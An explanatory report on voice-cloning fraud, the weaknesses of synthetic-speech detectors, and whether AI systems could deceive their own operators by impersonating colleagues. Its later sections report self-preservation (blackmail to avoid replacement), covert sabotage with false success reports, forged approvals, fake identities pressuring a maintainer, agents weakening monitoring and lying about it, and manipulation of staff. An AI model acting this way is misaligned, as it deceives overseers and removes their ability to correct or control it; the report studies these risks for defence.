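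Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing" and that AI had "fully defeated" the method, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. The January study supports a slightly weaker claim, since the verifier stopped between 17% and 57% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. But it still accepted at least 43% of each system's clones, which is too many for secure authentication, so Altman seems right that voiceprints should no longer be accepted.

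Suppliers have moved in different directions. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its call-centre product Connect Voice ID in May 2025 and set May 20, 2026 as the end of support. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* attributed the withdrawal to a lack of investment and expertise, so it is not clear evidence that cloning had made the product unsafe. Amazon directed its customers to Pindrop, which also offers voice authentication. Microsoft announced voice biometrics for its own call-centre software in August 2026. According to Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026), the feature can verify callers whether they are talking to an AI agent or a person, and one-time passwords are optional.

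Some banks are keeping voice verification and adding other checks. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes combining voice with a PIN or a security question, along with deepfake detection. A voice check adds little to a PIN if clones usually pass it. For example, if an attacker has a 5% chance of knowing the PIN and a clone that passes 80% of the time, requiring both checks lowers the attacker's chance of getting in from 5% to 4%, assuming the two chances are independent.

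## Detecting synthetic speech

A spoof detector scores how likely a stretch of audio is to be genuine, based on traces that speech generation leaves in the sound. A vocoder may add faint regular patterns at high frequencies, a codec may lose fine detail, and a text-to-speech model may put a stress or a pause in a slightly odd place. People miss many of these traces, and the software did far better than the players in Müller and Choong's listening game.

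Different cloning systems leave different traces, and a detector learns them from examples. King describes speech from a new kind of generator as a fundamental problem for the field. A criminal can use a new voice model on the day its developers release it, so a company should care most about how a detector performs on systems it was not trained on.

### How detectors work

The simplest common design measures the sound spectrum and gives the measurements to a statistical classifier. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ASVspoof 2021*, describe one that cuts a recording into overlapping frames of 30 milliseconds and measures the energy of each frame in 70 frequency bands. It condenses these into 20 numbers per frame and adds figures for how quickly the numbers are changing. One statistical model describes how such numbers are distributed in real speech, and another does the same for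 fakes. If $X$ stands for all the measurements from a recording, the score is

$$\log p(X \mid \text{bona fide}) - \log p(X \mid \text{spoof})$$

A positive score means the recording fits the model of real speech better. This design takes little compute, but it treats the frames almost separately, so it can miss an unnatural relationship between sounds half a second apart. On telephone speech, its equal error rate was 19.30%, compared with 9.26% for a detector that fed similar measurements into a neural network.

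AASIST, a detector from 2022, works directly on the waveform, so nobody has to choose which features of the audio to measure. Wang and colleagues used a version that takes four seconds of audio, or 64,000 samples. A first network turns the samples into a map of features across time and frequency, and AASIST treats regions of this map as the nodes of a graph. In a graph attention layer, each node combines information from the others, weighted by relevance. This lets the network relate a pattern at one frequency to an event at another moment in the clip. A last layer turns the result into a score. AASIST has about 300,000 adjustable parameters, very few by current standards.

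The newest detectors start from a large, general-purpose model trained on ordinary speech. XLS-R, a common choice, learned from 436,000 hours of recordings in 128 languages. Its training was self-supervised, which means the training task came from the recordings themselves and needed no human labels. A much smaller classifier then learns to separate real speech from fakes using XLS-R's internal representation of the sound. Some detectors use OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper in the same way, although Whisper learned from transcribed speech.

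XLS-R processes speech in 24 layers. The early layers mostly capture the acoustic signal, the middle ones speech sounds and rhythm, and the late ones language. In *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Beheshti, Rostami and Chen (2026) tested each layer separately and built a detector on four of them, two from the middle and two from later in the network. They left XLS-R unchanged and trained only 1.34 million parameters on top of it.

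### The ASVspoof competitions

Much of this research developed around ASVspoof, a series of public competitions in which teams try to separate real speech from fakes. The first, in 2015, covered synthetic and converted speech, and the second, in 2017, covered replayed recordings. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) reports on the third, which combined all three kinds of attack and attracted 63 teams. More than half of them beat the organisers' detectors.

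In 2021 the organisers sent speech through real telephone and internet-calling systems and released no new training data. The best team still reached an equal error rate of 1.32%. A separate task used compressed audio and fakes from more than 100 algorithms. For six weeks, teams could submit up to three times a day and see their results on part of the test data. The best error rate on that part fell from 11.6% to 0.10%, but the best on the rest was 15.6%. Yamagishi and colleagues saw this as a sign that teams had overfitted their detectors to the part for which they could see results.

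ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, was harder than earlier editions. Those used speech from around 100 people in an anechoic chamber, while this one drew on a collection of more than 4,000 speakers who had recorded themselves on many different devices. The people who contributed the fakes could test them against stand-in detectors and adjust their cloning systems. Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test included an adversarial filter, a small change to the sound intended to mislead the detector, the speaker verifier or both.

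The established detectors AASIST and RawNet2 had equal error rates of 29.12% and 36.04% in this competition. The best team that used only the competition's training data reached 8.61%. The best team in the open category, which allowed outside data and pretrained models, reached 2.59%.

The 2.59% equal error rate, like the published costs of combined systems, relies on a threshold set with knowledge of the correct answers. Wang and colleagues also scored every entry at a threshold fixed in advance. At that threshold, the open-category winner did no better than a system that accepts every fake, because its scores were on a different scale and all fell on the "real" side. The rules encouraged but did not require teams to calibrate their scores, and rescaling might solve much of the problem. The third-placed team had a slightly worse equal error rate, 3.42%, but performed well at the fixed threshold.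 A company that chose a detector by equal error rate alone could therefore choose the wrong one.

The later WildSpoof competition tests detection together with speaker verification. A public leaderboard, Speech DF Arena, now compares detectors across several existing datasets.

### What happens on unfamiliar speech

The equal error rate of the detector AASIST depends heavily on the test. It is 0.83% on the ASVspoof 2019 test, where the fakes include new attacks but the recordings come from the same source as the training data. On In-the-Wild, a collection of 31,779 real and fake clips that researchers gathered online, it is 34.8%, according to a survey that Beheshti and colleagues cite. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 43.01% for the same detector and collection. The two figures may come from differently trained copies. By either figure,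 AASIST is close to useless on these recordings, since guessing gives 50%.

Good results on the older test, ASVspoof 2019, are now weak evidence that a detector works well. *DetectZoo* (2026), which compares detectors across several media, calls the test largely saturated and treats one model's perfect score on it as a sign of severe overfitting. Beheshti and colleagues deliberately built a detector on poorly chosen layers of XLS-R. Its equal error rate was 0.39% on ASVspoof 2019 development data but averaged 25.28% on five unfamiliar collections.

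Detectors also struggle with fakes that people circulate. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains 56.5 hours of audio, along with video and images, from social media, detection platforms and public submissions. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading audio detectors lost about half their earlier score on this dataset. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing gives 0.5, so losing half would leave a nearly perfect detector close to guessing.

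Singh and colleagues ran their own tests in January 2026 on three recent text-to-speech models. They generated 4,000 clips with each and tried three published kinds of detector, with these equal error rates:

| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Whisper model with a classifier | 27.20% | 35.95% | 17.05% |
| XLS-R with weighted layers | 7.07% | 17.60% | 27.10% |
| XLS-R with AASIST on top | 9.18% | 19.57% | 23.25% |

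The Whisper detector was the worst of the three detectors on Dia2 and Maya1 but the best on MeloTTS. When the researchers set the threshold so that only 1% of fakes got through, the detectors rejected between 16% and 85% of real speech. Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, which sells a detector, and they report that it separated real speech from the output of all three models almost perfectly. The company tested its own product on fakes it had generated, so the result needs independent confirmation.

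In the RVCBench study, Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on clones from all 18 of the study's models, using 300 real recordings for comparison. They reported each model's median equal error rate across the nine detectors, which was 0.67% for OZSpeech and 41.33% for Qwen3-TTS. Five models had medians below 10%, and six had medians above 30%.

These medians make detection look somewhat worse than it is. Six of the nine detectors, including AASIST and RawNet2, had error rates above 30% on In-the-Wild in the comparison by Cui and colleagues, so the typical detector in the RVCBench test was not strong. But an attacker can choose a strong cloning model. CosyVoice and MGM-Omni, two of the stronger cloners in the benchmark, had medians of about 34% and 35%, compared with 12% and 0.67% for StyleTTS2 and OZSpeech, which gained little from longer voice samples. If that pattern holds more widely,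 the clones most likely to fool a colleague or a speaker verifier are also among the hardest to detect.

### Why detectors fail

A detector learns whatever separates the real clips from the fakes in its training data, even if the difference has nothing to do with how people speak. For example, the silence before and after speech can differ between real and fake recordings simply because of how the collection was prepared, so Beheshti and colleagues trimmed it off before training. Similarly, a detector trained on vocoder artefacts may find few of them in speech from a codec-based model. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on codec-generated fakes cut the average equal error rate by 41.4%.

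A detector can fail on unfamiliar speech even when the synthesiser that produced it is old. In *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024), researchers trained the detector AASIST on deliberately distorted speech and entered it in the ASVspoof 5 challenge. The training lowered its equal error rate only from 29.1% to 25.3%. The detector did best on XTTS, a modern system that clones a voice from a short sample. On MaryTTS, a much older kind of synthesiser, it did no better than a rule that accepts or rejects everything.

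Deliberate evasion is harder to measure. The detector by Beheshti and colleagues had an equal error rate of 0.86% on ASVspoof 5's development data and 11.03% on its final test. They attribute the gap to adversarial filters, which appear only in the final test. But Wang and colleagues report that the final test also used different cloning systems and added compression, so the gap can't be attributed to the filters alone.

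**Telephone lines.** Telephone audio is often sampled at 8 kHz, which limits it to frequencies below 4 kHz. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that vocoder artefacts are concentrated between 4 and 8 kHz, so an ordinary phone line may remove much of what a detector relies on. The distortion-trained AASIST also did poorly at this sampling rate. The 1.32% result from 2021 shows that a detector can work on telephone audio, but the fakes in that task came from 13 algorithms that had already appeared in the 2019 test. With a phone call from a new cloning system, a detector has to handle both an unfamiliar algorithm and the effects of the phone line.

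Training on distorted speech may help one detector and harm another. Training on noisy speech undid most of the damage that noise did to Hong and colleagues' detector. Cui and colleagues combined noise with changes in speed and volume, which raised the error rate of a Whisper-based detector from 1.19% to 3.57%. Training that detector on the same distortions raised its error rate further, from 1.19% to 2.33% on clean speech and from 3.57% to 4.68% on distorted speech.

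Researchers know less about detecting synthetic speech in short clips and live calls. AASIST's four-second window is longer than many turns in a phone call. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which larger speech models did better on short clips, but the task was language identification. They also note that most detectors expect a complete recording and that research on streaming audio is sparse. During a call, a detector has to produce a result before the operator acts, and may have to do so repeatedly. A three-minute call contains 45 four-second windows. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of real windows, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 90% of genuine calls ($1 - 0.95^{45}$). Errors within one call are surely related, so the true figure would be lower, but a live detector still has to combine its scores over time instead of reacting to each one.

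### The best results of 2026

Detectors have improved a great deal since AASIST. Beheshti and colleagues trained a detector only on ASVspoof 2019, leaving the pretrained speech model XLS-R unchanged, and it reached an equal error rate of 4.94% on the In-the-Wild dataset. The best earlier detector that also left XLS-R unchanged had a rate of 6.90%. The new detector's 3.22% on the ASVspoof 2019 test is worse than AASIST's result, but this is a good tradeoff for anyone facing unfamiliar fakes.

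Beheshti and colleagues chose their four layers partly by how well each did on the collections they later used for testing, a weakness they acknowledge. They report that leaving out any one collection changed the choice of layers only slightly, and that the detector did well on the ASVspoof 5 development data, which had played no part in the choice. The 4.94% figure may still be a little optimistic.

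In October 2026, Cui and colleagues published a detector that adds two components to Whisper. The first compresses Whisper's features to several sizes and selects a mixture for each recording, because some fakes have obvious flaws and others have very subtle ones. The second makes small changes to the 4–8 kHz band during training, choosing those that most disrupt detection, so that the detector doesn't learn to rely too heavily on fragile high-frequency cues. The detector averaged 1.51% across five collections, including 3.14% on In-the-Wild.

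| Detector | Training data | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | ASVspoof 2019; retrained for ASVspoof 5 | 0.83% | 34.8% or 43.0% | 29.1% |
| Beheshti and colleagues | ASVspoof 2019 | 3.22% | 4.94% | 11.03% |
| Cui and colleagues | SpeechFake | 0.93% | 3.14% | Not reported |
| Best open entry, ASVspoof 5 | Outside data allowed | Not reported | Not reported | 2.59% |

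Most of the improvement over AASIST seems to come from using a large general speech model and training it on a wide variety of fakes. Without the two new components, Whisper trained on the same data as the full system already had an average error rate of 2.18%. Adding the components cut the remaining errors by about 30%. The training data comes from a collection called SpeechFake and includes more than 630,000 fake clips. The full collection covers 40 generation tools.

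Other detectors have lower error rates on In-the-Wild. MoLEx, for example, has 0.03% there but 31.94% on ADD 2022, a Mandarin collection on which the detector by Cui and colleagues has 1.87%. Cui and colleagues took the other detectors' results from Speech DF Arena and warn that the developers used different training data, some of it undisclosed. Even versions of a detector from the same team can rank differently on different collections. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) gives results for nine configurations, and the one with the lowest error rate on In-the-Wild, 2.47%, had the highest on ASVspoof 5, 17.13%.

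The 1.51% average also comes from five collections that date from 2022 or earlier, so their fakes predate the voice models that Singh and colleagues tested. In a separate test, a smaller version of the detector did very well, at 0.53%, on commercial services absent from its training data, but those clips were part of SpeechFake too. Nobody has yet shown that either version would do as well on Qwen3-TTS or its successors.

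### What an alarm means when fakes are rare

Suppose a detector misses 5% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, roughly the error rate Beheshti and colleagues achieved on In-the-Wild. A company's staff take 10,000 calls in a month, one of which uses a cloned voice. The detector has a 95% chance of flagging that call, but it will also flag 5% of the 9,999 genuine calls. Staff would face about 500 false alarms and at most one correct one.

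In general, if $\pi$ is the share of calls that are fake, $m$ the share of fakes that the detector misses and $f$ the share of genuine calls that it flags, then

$$P(\text{fake} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

If one clip in 10,000 is fake ($\pi = 0.0001$) and a detector misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of real clips ($m = f = 0.05$), only 0.19% of its alarms are correct. People would soon stop taking such alarms seriously. This problem is easy to miss in test collections because they contain so many fakes, about 80% of the clips in the final ASVspoof 5 test.

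The answer changes if the company screens only calls that ask for something dangerous, such as a new password, wider permissions or a change to monitoring. Suppose there are 100 of these a month and the fake is among them:

| Calls screened | Fakes among them | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.19% |
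| 100 high-stakes calls | 1 | 0.95 | 5 | 16% |
| 20 of the highest-stakes calls | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |

The last row matches the 5% share of fakes that the ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed. The detector is the same in every row, but its alarms become more reliable because the company has excluded thousands of genuine calls that could only have caused false alarms. The drawback is that nobody screens a call in which an impostor just chats to build trust or asks who is on duty.

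The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. Each of the 100 high-stakes calls has a 1% chance of being the fake before the detector runs. If the detector's error rate is 5%, that chance falls to about 0.05% for a call that raises no alarm. If the error rate is 41%, the median for Qwen3-TTS in RVCBench, the chance falls only to about 0.7%. The operator can't tell which figure applies, because the caller chose the cloning system. The absence of an alarm should therefore never count as approval for a request.

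An alarm doesn't establish that the caller is dishonest. Companies increasingly use AI agents for legitimate calls, and some people with motor neurone disease speak through a synthetic voice. A detector also can't identify whether the speech comes from a person, an agent following a person's orders or an AI system acting on its own. A skilled human mimic's speech isn't synthetic, so a detector would flag it only by mistake. If the company's own AI systems are among the possible callers, they should have no access to the detector's settings or scores, which could help them evade it. Contributors to ASVspoof 5 used feedback from stand-in detectors to improve their fakes.

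An alarm on a high-stakes call is a good reason to stop and make a separate-channel check, confirming the request by a route the caller does not control. But a company with only 100 high-stakes requests a month can check every one, and then the detector changes very little about what the operator does. Counting alarms across all calls doesn't help much either, because ten cloned calls would add only about nine alarms to the usual 500, and that total would vary by about 20 from month to month by chance.

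Detectors are more useful when there is already another reason to suspect a fake. If an employee reports a strange call and investigators think there is a 50% chance it was fake, an alarm from a detector that is wrong 5% of the time raises that to 95%. Investigators can also work from the full recording, run several detectors and take their time. If it was a video call, they can compare the picture with the sound, which King expects to make detection easier.

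## Evidence that an AI system could deceive its own operators by voice

People were behind all the company frauds, and researchers or criminals set up the automated callers. An AI system that called one of its operators in a colleague's voice without instruction would need a reason as well as the means. Evidence on whether AI systems would have such a reason comes mostly from written exchanges in simulated companies, and from a few incidents in 2026 in which agents tried to deceive real people online.

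### Manipulation attacks and deceived insiders

A manipulation attack, in the sense used by Dassanayake and colleagues, has to harm the employee or the company as well as benefit the misaligned AI system. Their paper is about systems that a developer uses inside the company, where staff still make the final decisions. It divides incentives, persuasion and deception into two forms each:

| Category | Form | Example at an AI company |
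|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Inducement | The system promises an employee a future reward for helping it |
| Incentives | Coercion | It threatens to reveal something embarrassing |
| Persuasion | Rational | It argues that wider access would speed up safety research |
| Persuasion | Non-rational | It plays on guilt or loyalty when researchers hesitate |
| Deception | Explicit | It poses as a colleague |
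| Deception | Implicit | It leaves an important fact out of a summary |

A call in a cloned voice is explicit deception. The fake colleague may also flatter or threaten the operator, but this works only while the operator believes the colleague is real. The paper ranks 38 techniques from least to most complex and puts sophisticated impersonation 35th. That ranking looks out of date for voice, since free software can now copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

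An employee who has been bribed or blackmailed, or who has come to believe that the AI system deserves its freedom, knows they are helping it and may hide that. One who obeys a cloned voice thinks they are helping a colleague, so vetting staff for loyalty won't prevent this. Teaching staff to distrust what the AI system tells them won't prevent it either, because they don't know the system is the one speaking. But a deceived employee has less reason to cover anything up, and may well raise the alarm as soon as the real colleague denies having called.

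Dassanayake and colleagues argue that misaligned systems would probably attempt manipulation, that they would probably succeed against a company without specific defences, and that their success could be catastrophic if it let a system operate without oversight. The claim that they would probably succeed relies heavily on studies of persuasion. In one, GPT-4 outperformed humans in 64% of debates by using a little demographic information to adapt its arguments. A system impersonating an employee's boss needs less of this skill, because many employees are already willing to do what their boss asks.

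In July 2025 the same researchers thought it unlikely that existing models could carry out advanced manipulation attacks, citing weak long-term planning and a poor understanding of what other people believe. Models have become far more capable since then, and one phone call requires less planning than gaining a team's trust over months.

### Six conditions

A harmful call of this kind requires six conditions to hold at once:

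| Condition | Shown | Plausible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that deception serves | Models have deceived people in simulations, and one agent tried it on real people to finish a task | An agent at work meets an obstacle that only an operator can remove | How often this would happen in ordinary use |
| The ability to imitate a voice | Good cloning models are free to download, and agents can install software | An agent uses such a model in a live call | How long it could keep up an imitation of a close colleague |
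| Samples of that voice | About ten seconds is enough, and many people have that much online | The system can open recorded meetings | How many companies give their AI systems this access |
| A way to place a call | Agents make calls when people set them up to | An agent arranges phone service unprompted, as one owner says his did | Whether a company's controls would stop it |
| A listener with authority | Employees have complied with impostors, and volunteers with automated callers | Operators of AI systems would respond similarly | Their actual compliance rate |
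| No later check | One person's instruction was enough to move money in some frauds | One operator can change a permission or a monitoring setting alone | How many AI companies allow this |

The evidence about phone access is mostly anecdotal. In early 2026, the software executive Alex Finn said that his AI assistant had obtained a phone number overnight, connected itself to a voice service and waited until he woke up to call him. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that operate a person's computer. NDTV's *Won't Stop Calling* reports his account and a sceptical reply that he had given the system the tools and permissions to do this. *Agents Unleashed* also presents the story as Finn's claim. The assistant did not imitate anyone on the call.

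A journalist writing in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* directly asked a similar assistant to call and told it to set itself up to do so. The assistant had already downloaded and installed transcription software when the journalist sent it some voice memos. Agents with full control of a personal computer can therefore acquire new abilities with little help. A company network may or may not be much more restrictive.

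The probability that all six conditions hold is the product of their probabilities, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

$$P(\text{harmful call}) = P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\cdots P(C_6 \mid C_1,\ldots,C_5)$$

Listing many conditions can make the chance that all of them hold look reassuringly small. If each of the six had an independent 50% chance, all would hold 1.6% of the time ($0.5^6$). But three of them (a cloning tool, voice samples and phone access) may all depend on whether the company has given the agent broad permissions. If those three always held or failed together, the chance would be 6.25% ($0.5^4$), four times as high. These numbers are invented. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities, of which the first is the most doubtful.

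### Tests in simulated companies

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether a model would act against the people in charge of it, described in the model's *System Card* (2025). Anthropic gave the model access to emails in a fictional workplace. The emails implied that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

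In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs, even when emails described the model's replacement as more capable and sharing its values. The rate was higher if the replacement seemed to have different values, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* notes that the model had no ethical alternatives.

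In this test, the model used coercion and had no need to impersonate anyone. The test is evidence that a model might act against an operator in an extreme situation, which is part of the first condition, but it doesn't show how readily a model would impersonate a colleague.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on a related evaluation, in which Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The improvement does not seem to come only from training on scenarios like those in the test. In experiments on an older model, training on good behaviour in very similar scenarios reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Adding ethical reasoning to the training examples reduced the rate to 3%, as did training on a small set of quite different conversations in which the model advised users who faced a moral dilemma.

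A perfect score is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. In the system card for Haiku 4.5, which Willison also quotes, Anthropic withheld full results for its blackmail scenarios because the model's outputs had often identified them as tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suppressed this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate then rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic says that its audits can't yet rule out scenarios in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

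Lynch and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, also ran new simulations on models from six developers. In one, the model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The project lead has overruled its objection to a planned training run, which it believes would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The researchers ran this simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 simulations and concealed it in 11. In one of those, it arranged for the training run to finish normally but have no effect, then reported success. It admitted this only after the project lead asked pointed questions.

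Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised action once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, although they often intervened openly. These rates are rough because each model had only 20 runs. Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, given its 11 out of 20, and a model with no covert runs could still have a true rate of up to 16% (95% Wilson intervals). Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may target that model's weaknesses. Twelve of Gemini's 20 runs included a remark by the model that it might be in a test.

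Gemini came closer to impersonation in a simulated cybersecurity job. It read messages about a review that might restrict its autonomy, and then its manager gave it loose instructions and left on a flight. Gemini implemented unauthorised security procedures and recorded her as having approved them. A cloned voice could also be used to fake an approval, but the caller would have to keep up a conversation, which isn't needed to forge a name in a record.

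Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) covers another Anthropic assessment from 2026, which found Claude Opus 4.6 more willing than earlier models to "manipulate or deceive other participants" in certain test environments when researchers told it to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. Anthropic still considered the overall risk of harmful action by its models low but not negligible.

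According to hugobowne's notes on the system card in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions and no long-running strategic deception. At that rate, ten million completions could still include up to 20 dishonest ones. The figure also includes only the dishonesty that the monitoring recognised.

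In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal, cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that in those tests the model could exceed its instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

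The Astra result is not clear evidence of intent to deceive, because an inaccurate account could be a lie or a mistake. It is still relevant because operators often rely on an agent's own report when they decide what to allow next, and a false report can mislead them without any impersonation.

### The agent that invented people

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered the closest real parallel in July 2026, while testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve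 the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. One of those runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine came from the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. But the nine runs were not independent of each other, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

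Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and its targets were real people. In those respects the incident is better evidence than any simulation. But it differs from a voice-cloning attack on operators. The agent wrote messages and made no calls, and it targeted outsiders, not the AISI staff running it. It also invented people, which is easier than imitating a colleague because nobody knows how an invented person normally behaves.

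Less detailed reports describe other deception by agents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form despite instructions not to, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026). SecurityWeek summarises two incidents inside a company in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. One of the agents then gave a false answer about it. That case is the closest to an AI system deceiving its operator, because the deception concerned the company's own oversight.

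### Whether the set-up is to blame

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing such systems as "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In her view, the phrase hides the human decisions that made the AISI incident possible. Machine-learning systems have long found shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but violate their designers' intent. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

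Her objection applies even more strongly to the blackmail test, in which Anthropic supplied both the motive and the compromising emails. It also applies to an incident from early 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which included "Don't stand down", according to Solvea's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*.

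It explains less about AISI's worst case. AISI admits some of its prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within the rules. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering. But in some runs the agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. A request to break into a simulated network doesn't obviously include inventing people to pressure a stranger.

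Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the incidents should be taken "extremely seriously". He points out in the same article that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, even though these companies have billions of dollars of incentive to eliminate it. This suggests that the problem is hard to train away and isn't specific to one company's methods. He also says the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

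Anthropic's analysis of incidents in its own cybersecurity tests partly supports both of them. Anthropic found no sign of a separate agenda, since the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given and sometimes tried to stop the task. But when the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, despite acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

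An agent may not need a hidden aim to deceive an operator. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a job by Friday, and the agent lacks a permission that only one administrator can grant. Impersonating the administrator's manager on a call would help it complete an ordinary task. Because the task is the company's own, this might fall outside a strict reading of "manipulation attack", but the call would still deceive the administrator. Clear limits and achievable tasks should make this kind of deception less likely, but they would do less to prevent deception by a system that was concealing a goal of its own.

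### Arguments for and against a distinct risk from voice

An AI system that works with employees every day can often get what it wants by asking them. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was a workplace assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and believed that the company was publishing a misleading safety result. Leadership told it to drop the matter, and technical restrictions stopped it from contacting outsiders. The model then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior researcher, kept her informed of the stakes and drafted a question, which she posted where other companies' researchers could see it.

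The assistant did all this in writing and under its own name, and it warned the researcher that she might lose her job. The simulation shows that a model can look for human help without pretending to be human, but not how easily a real employee would give in, because another AI model played the researcher. In the training-run scenario, Gemini didn't need human help because it already had permission to edit the files.

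Phone calls are also conspicuous. The real manager may be sitting in the next room or may mention the next morning that they never called. Suppose a system calls one employee after another, and each call has a probability $c$ of getting what the system wants, a probability $r$ of prompting a report to the security team, and otherwise leads to nothing. If these probabilities stay the same, the chance that a success comes before the first report is

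$$\frac{c}{c+r}$$

Of the most strongly warned secretaries, 33% gave information to Figueiredo's automated caller. If an AI system's calls succeed at that rate ($c = 0.33$) and a third of its calls are reported, it has an even chance of succeeding before anyone reports it. If only 5% are reported, its chance is about 87%. The reporting rates are invented, and a company's operators might comply less often than the secretaries did. But the calculation shows that a suspicious call helps the company stop the system only if an employee reports it.

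The main argument for treating voice separately is that people use calls to confirm written messages. In most of the frauds with a known sequence, a written message made the request and a voice then made it believable. Staff would trust an AI system's own request only as much as they trust the system, which may not be much at a careful AI company, whereas a request in a manager's voice carries the manager's authority. If employees become warier of written requests, they may rely more on quick calls to check them, which would make a convincing imitation more useful.

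A call also leaves less evidence than the written messages that let Lynch and colleagues reconstruct what the assistant did.

A cloned voice would probably add little as a first approach, since a system with access to staff has easier ways to begin. It could help a lot in confirming a request that an employee would otherwise question. The risk is greatest where company policy treats a call as sufficient proof, and much smaller where the employee has to verify the request another way.

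### Known cases

As of early December 2026, no AI system is publicly known to have called one of its own operators in a colleague's cloned voice without being instructed to. Finn's assistant is the nearest example of an unprompted call, but it identified itself. GPT-4o accidentally imitated its users' voices, with no attempt to deceive. The AISI incident involved uninstructed deception but no voice.

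People have for some time demonstrated AI voice calls and AI concealment separately. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* describes two separate projects that members of the group, which works on AI alignment at MIT, presented to congressional staff in Washington in February 2025. In one, people directed a system that used a language model and synthetic voices to place automated calls to businesses. The other showed a model concealing its preferences when it detected human oversight.

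The lack of known cases is slightly more informative here than it is for attacks by criminals. AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed embarrassing incidents with their agents in 2026, so a company that discovered a deceptive call from its own AI system might well have disclosed that too. But a company might not discover the call. AISI's agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for about three days when general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, which led staff to notice the problem.

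## Verifying who is asking

A voice never proves who is making a request. An operator who gets a suspicious call can therefore follow the same rule without working out whether the caller is a criminal, an AI agent or one of the company's own systems. They can listen, write down the request and start a check, but they act only after something other than the voice has confirmed who is asking.

With this rule, staff don't have to judge how natural a voice sounds, which they do badly. They can also verify a real manager's identity without implying that the manager might be a fake.

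### Comparing the checks

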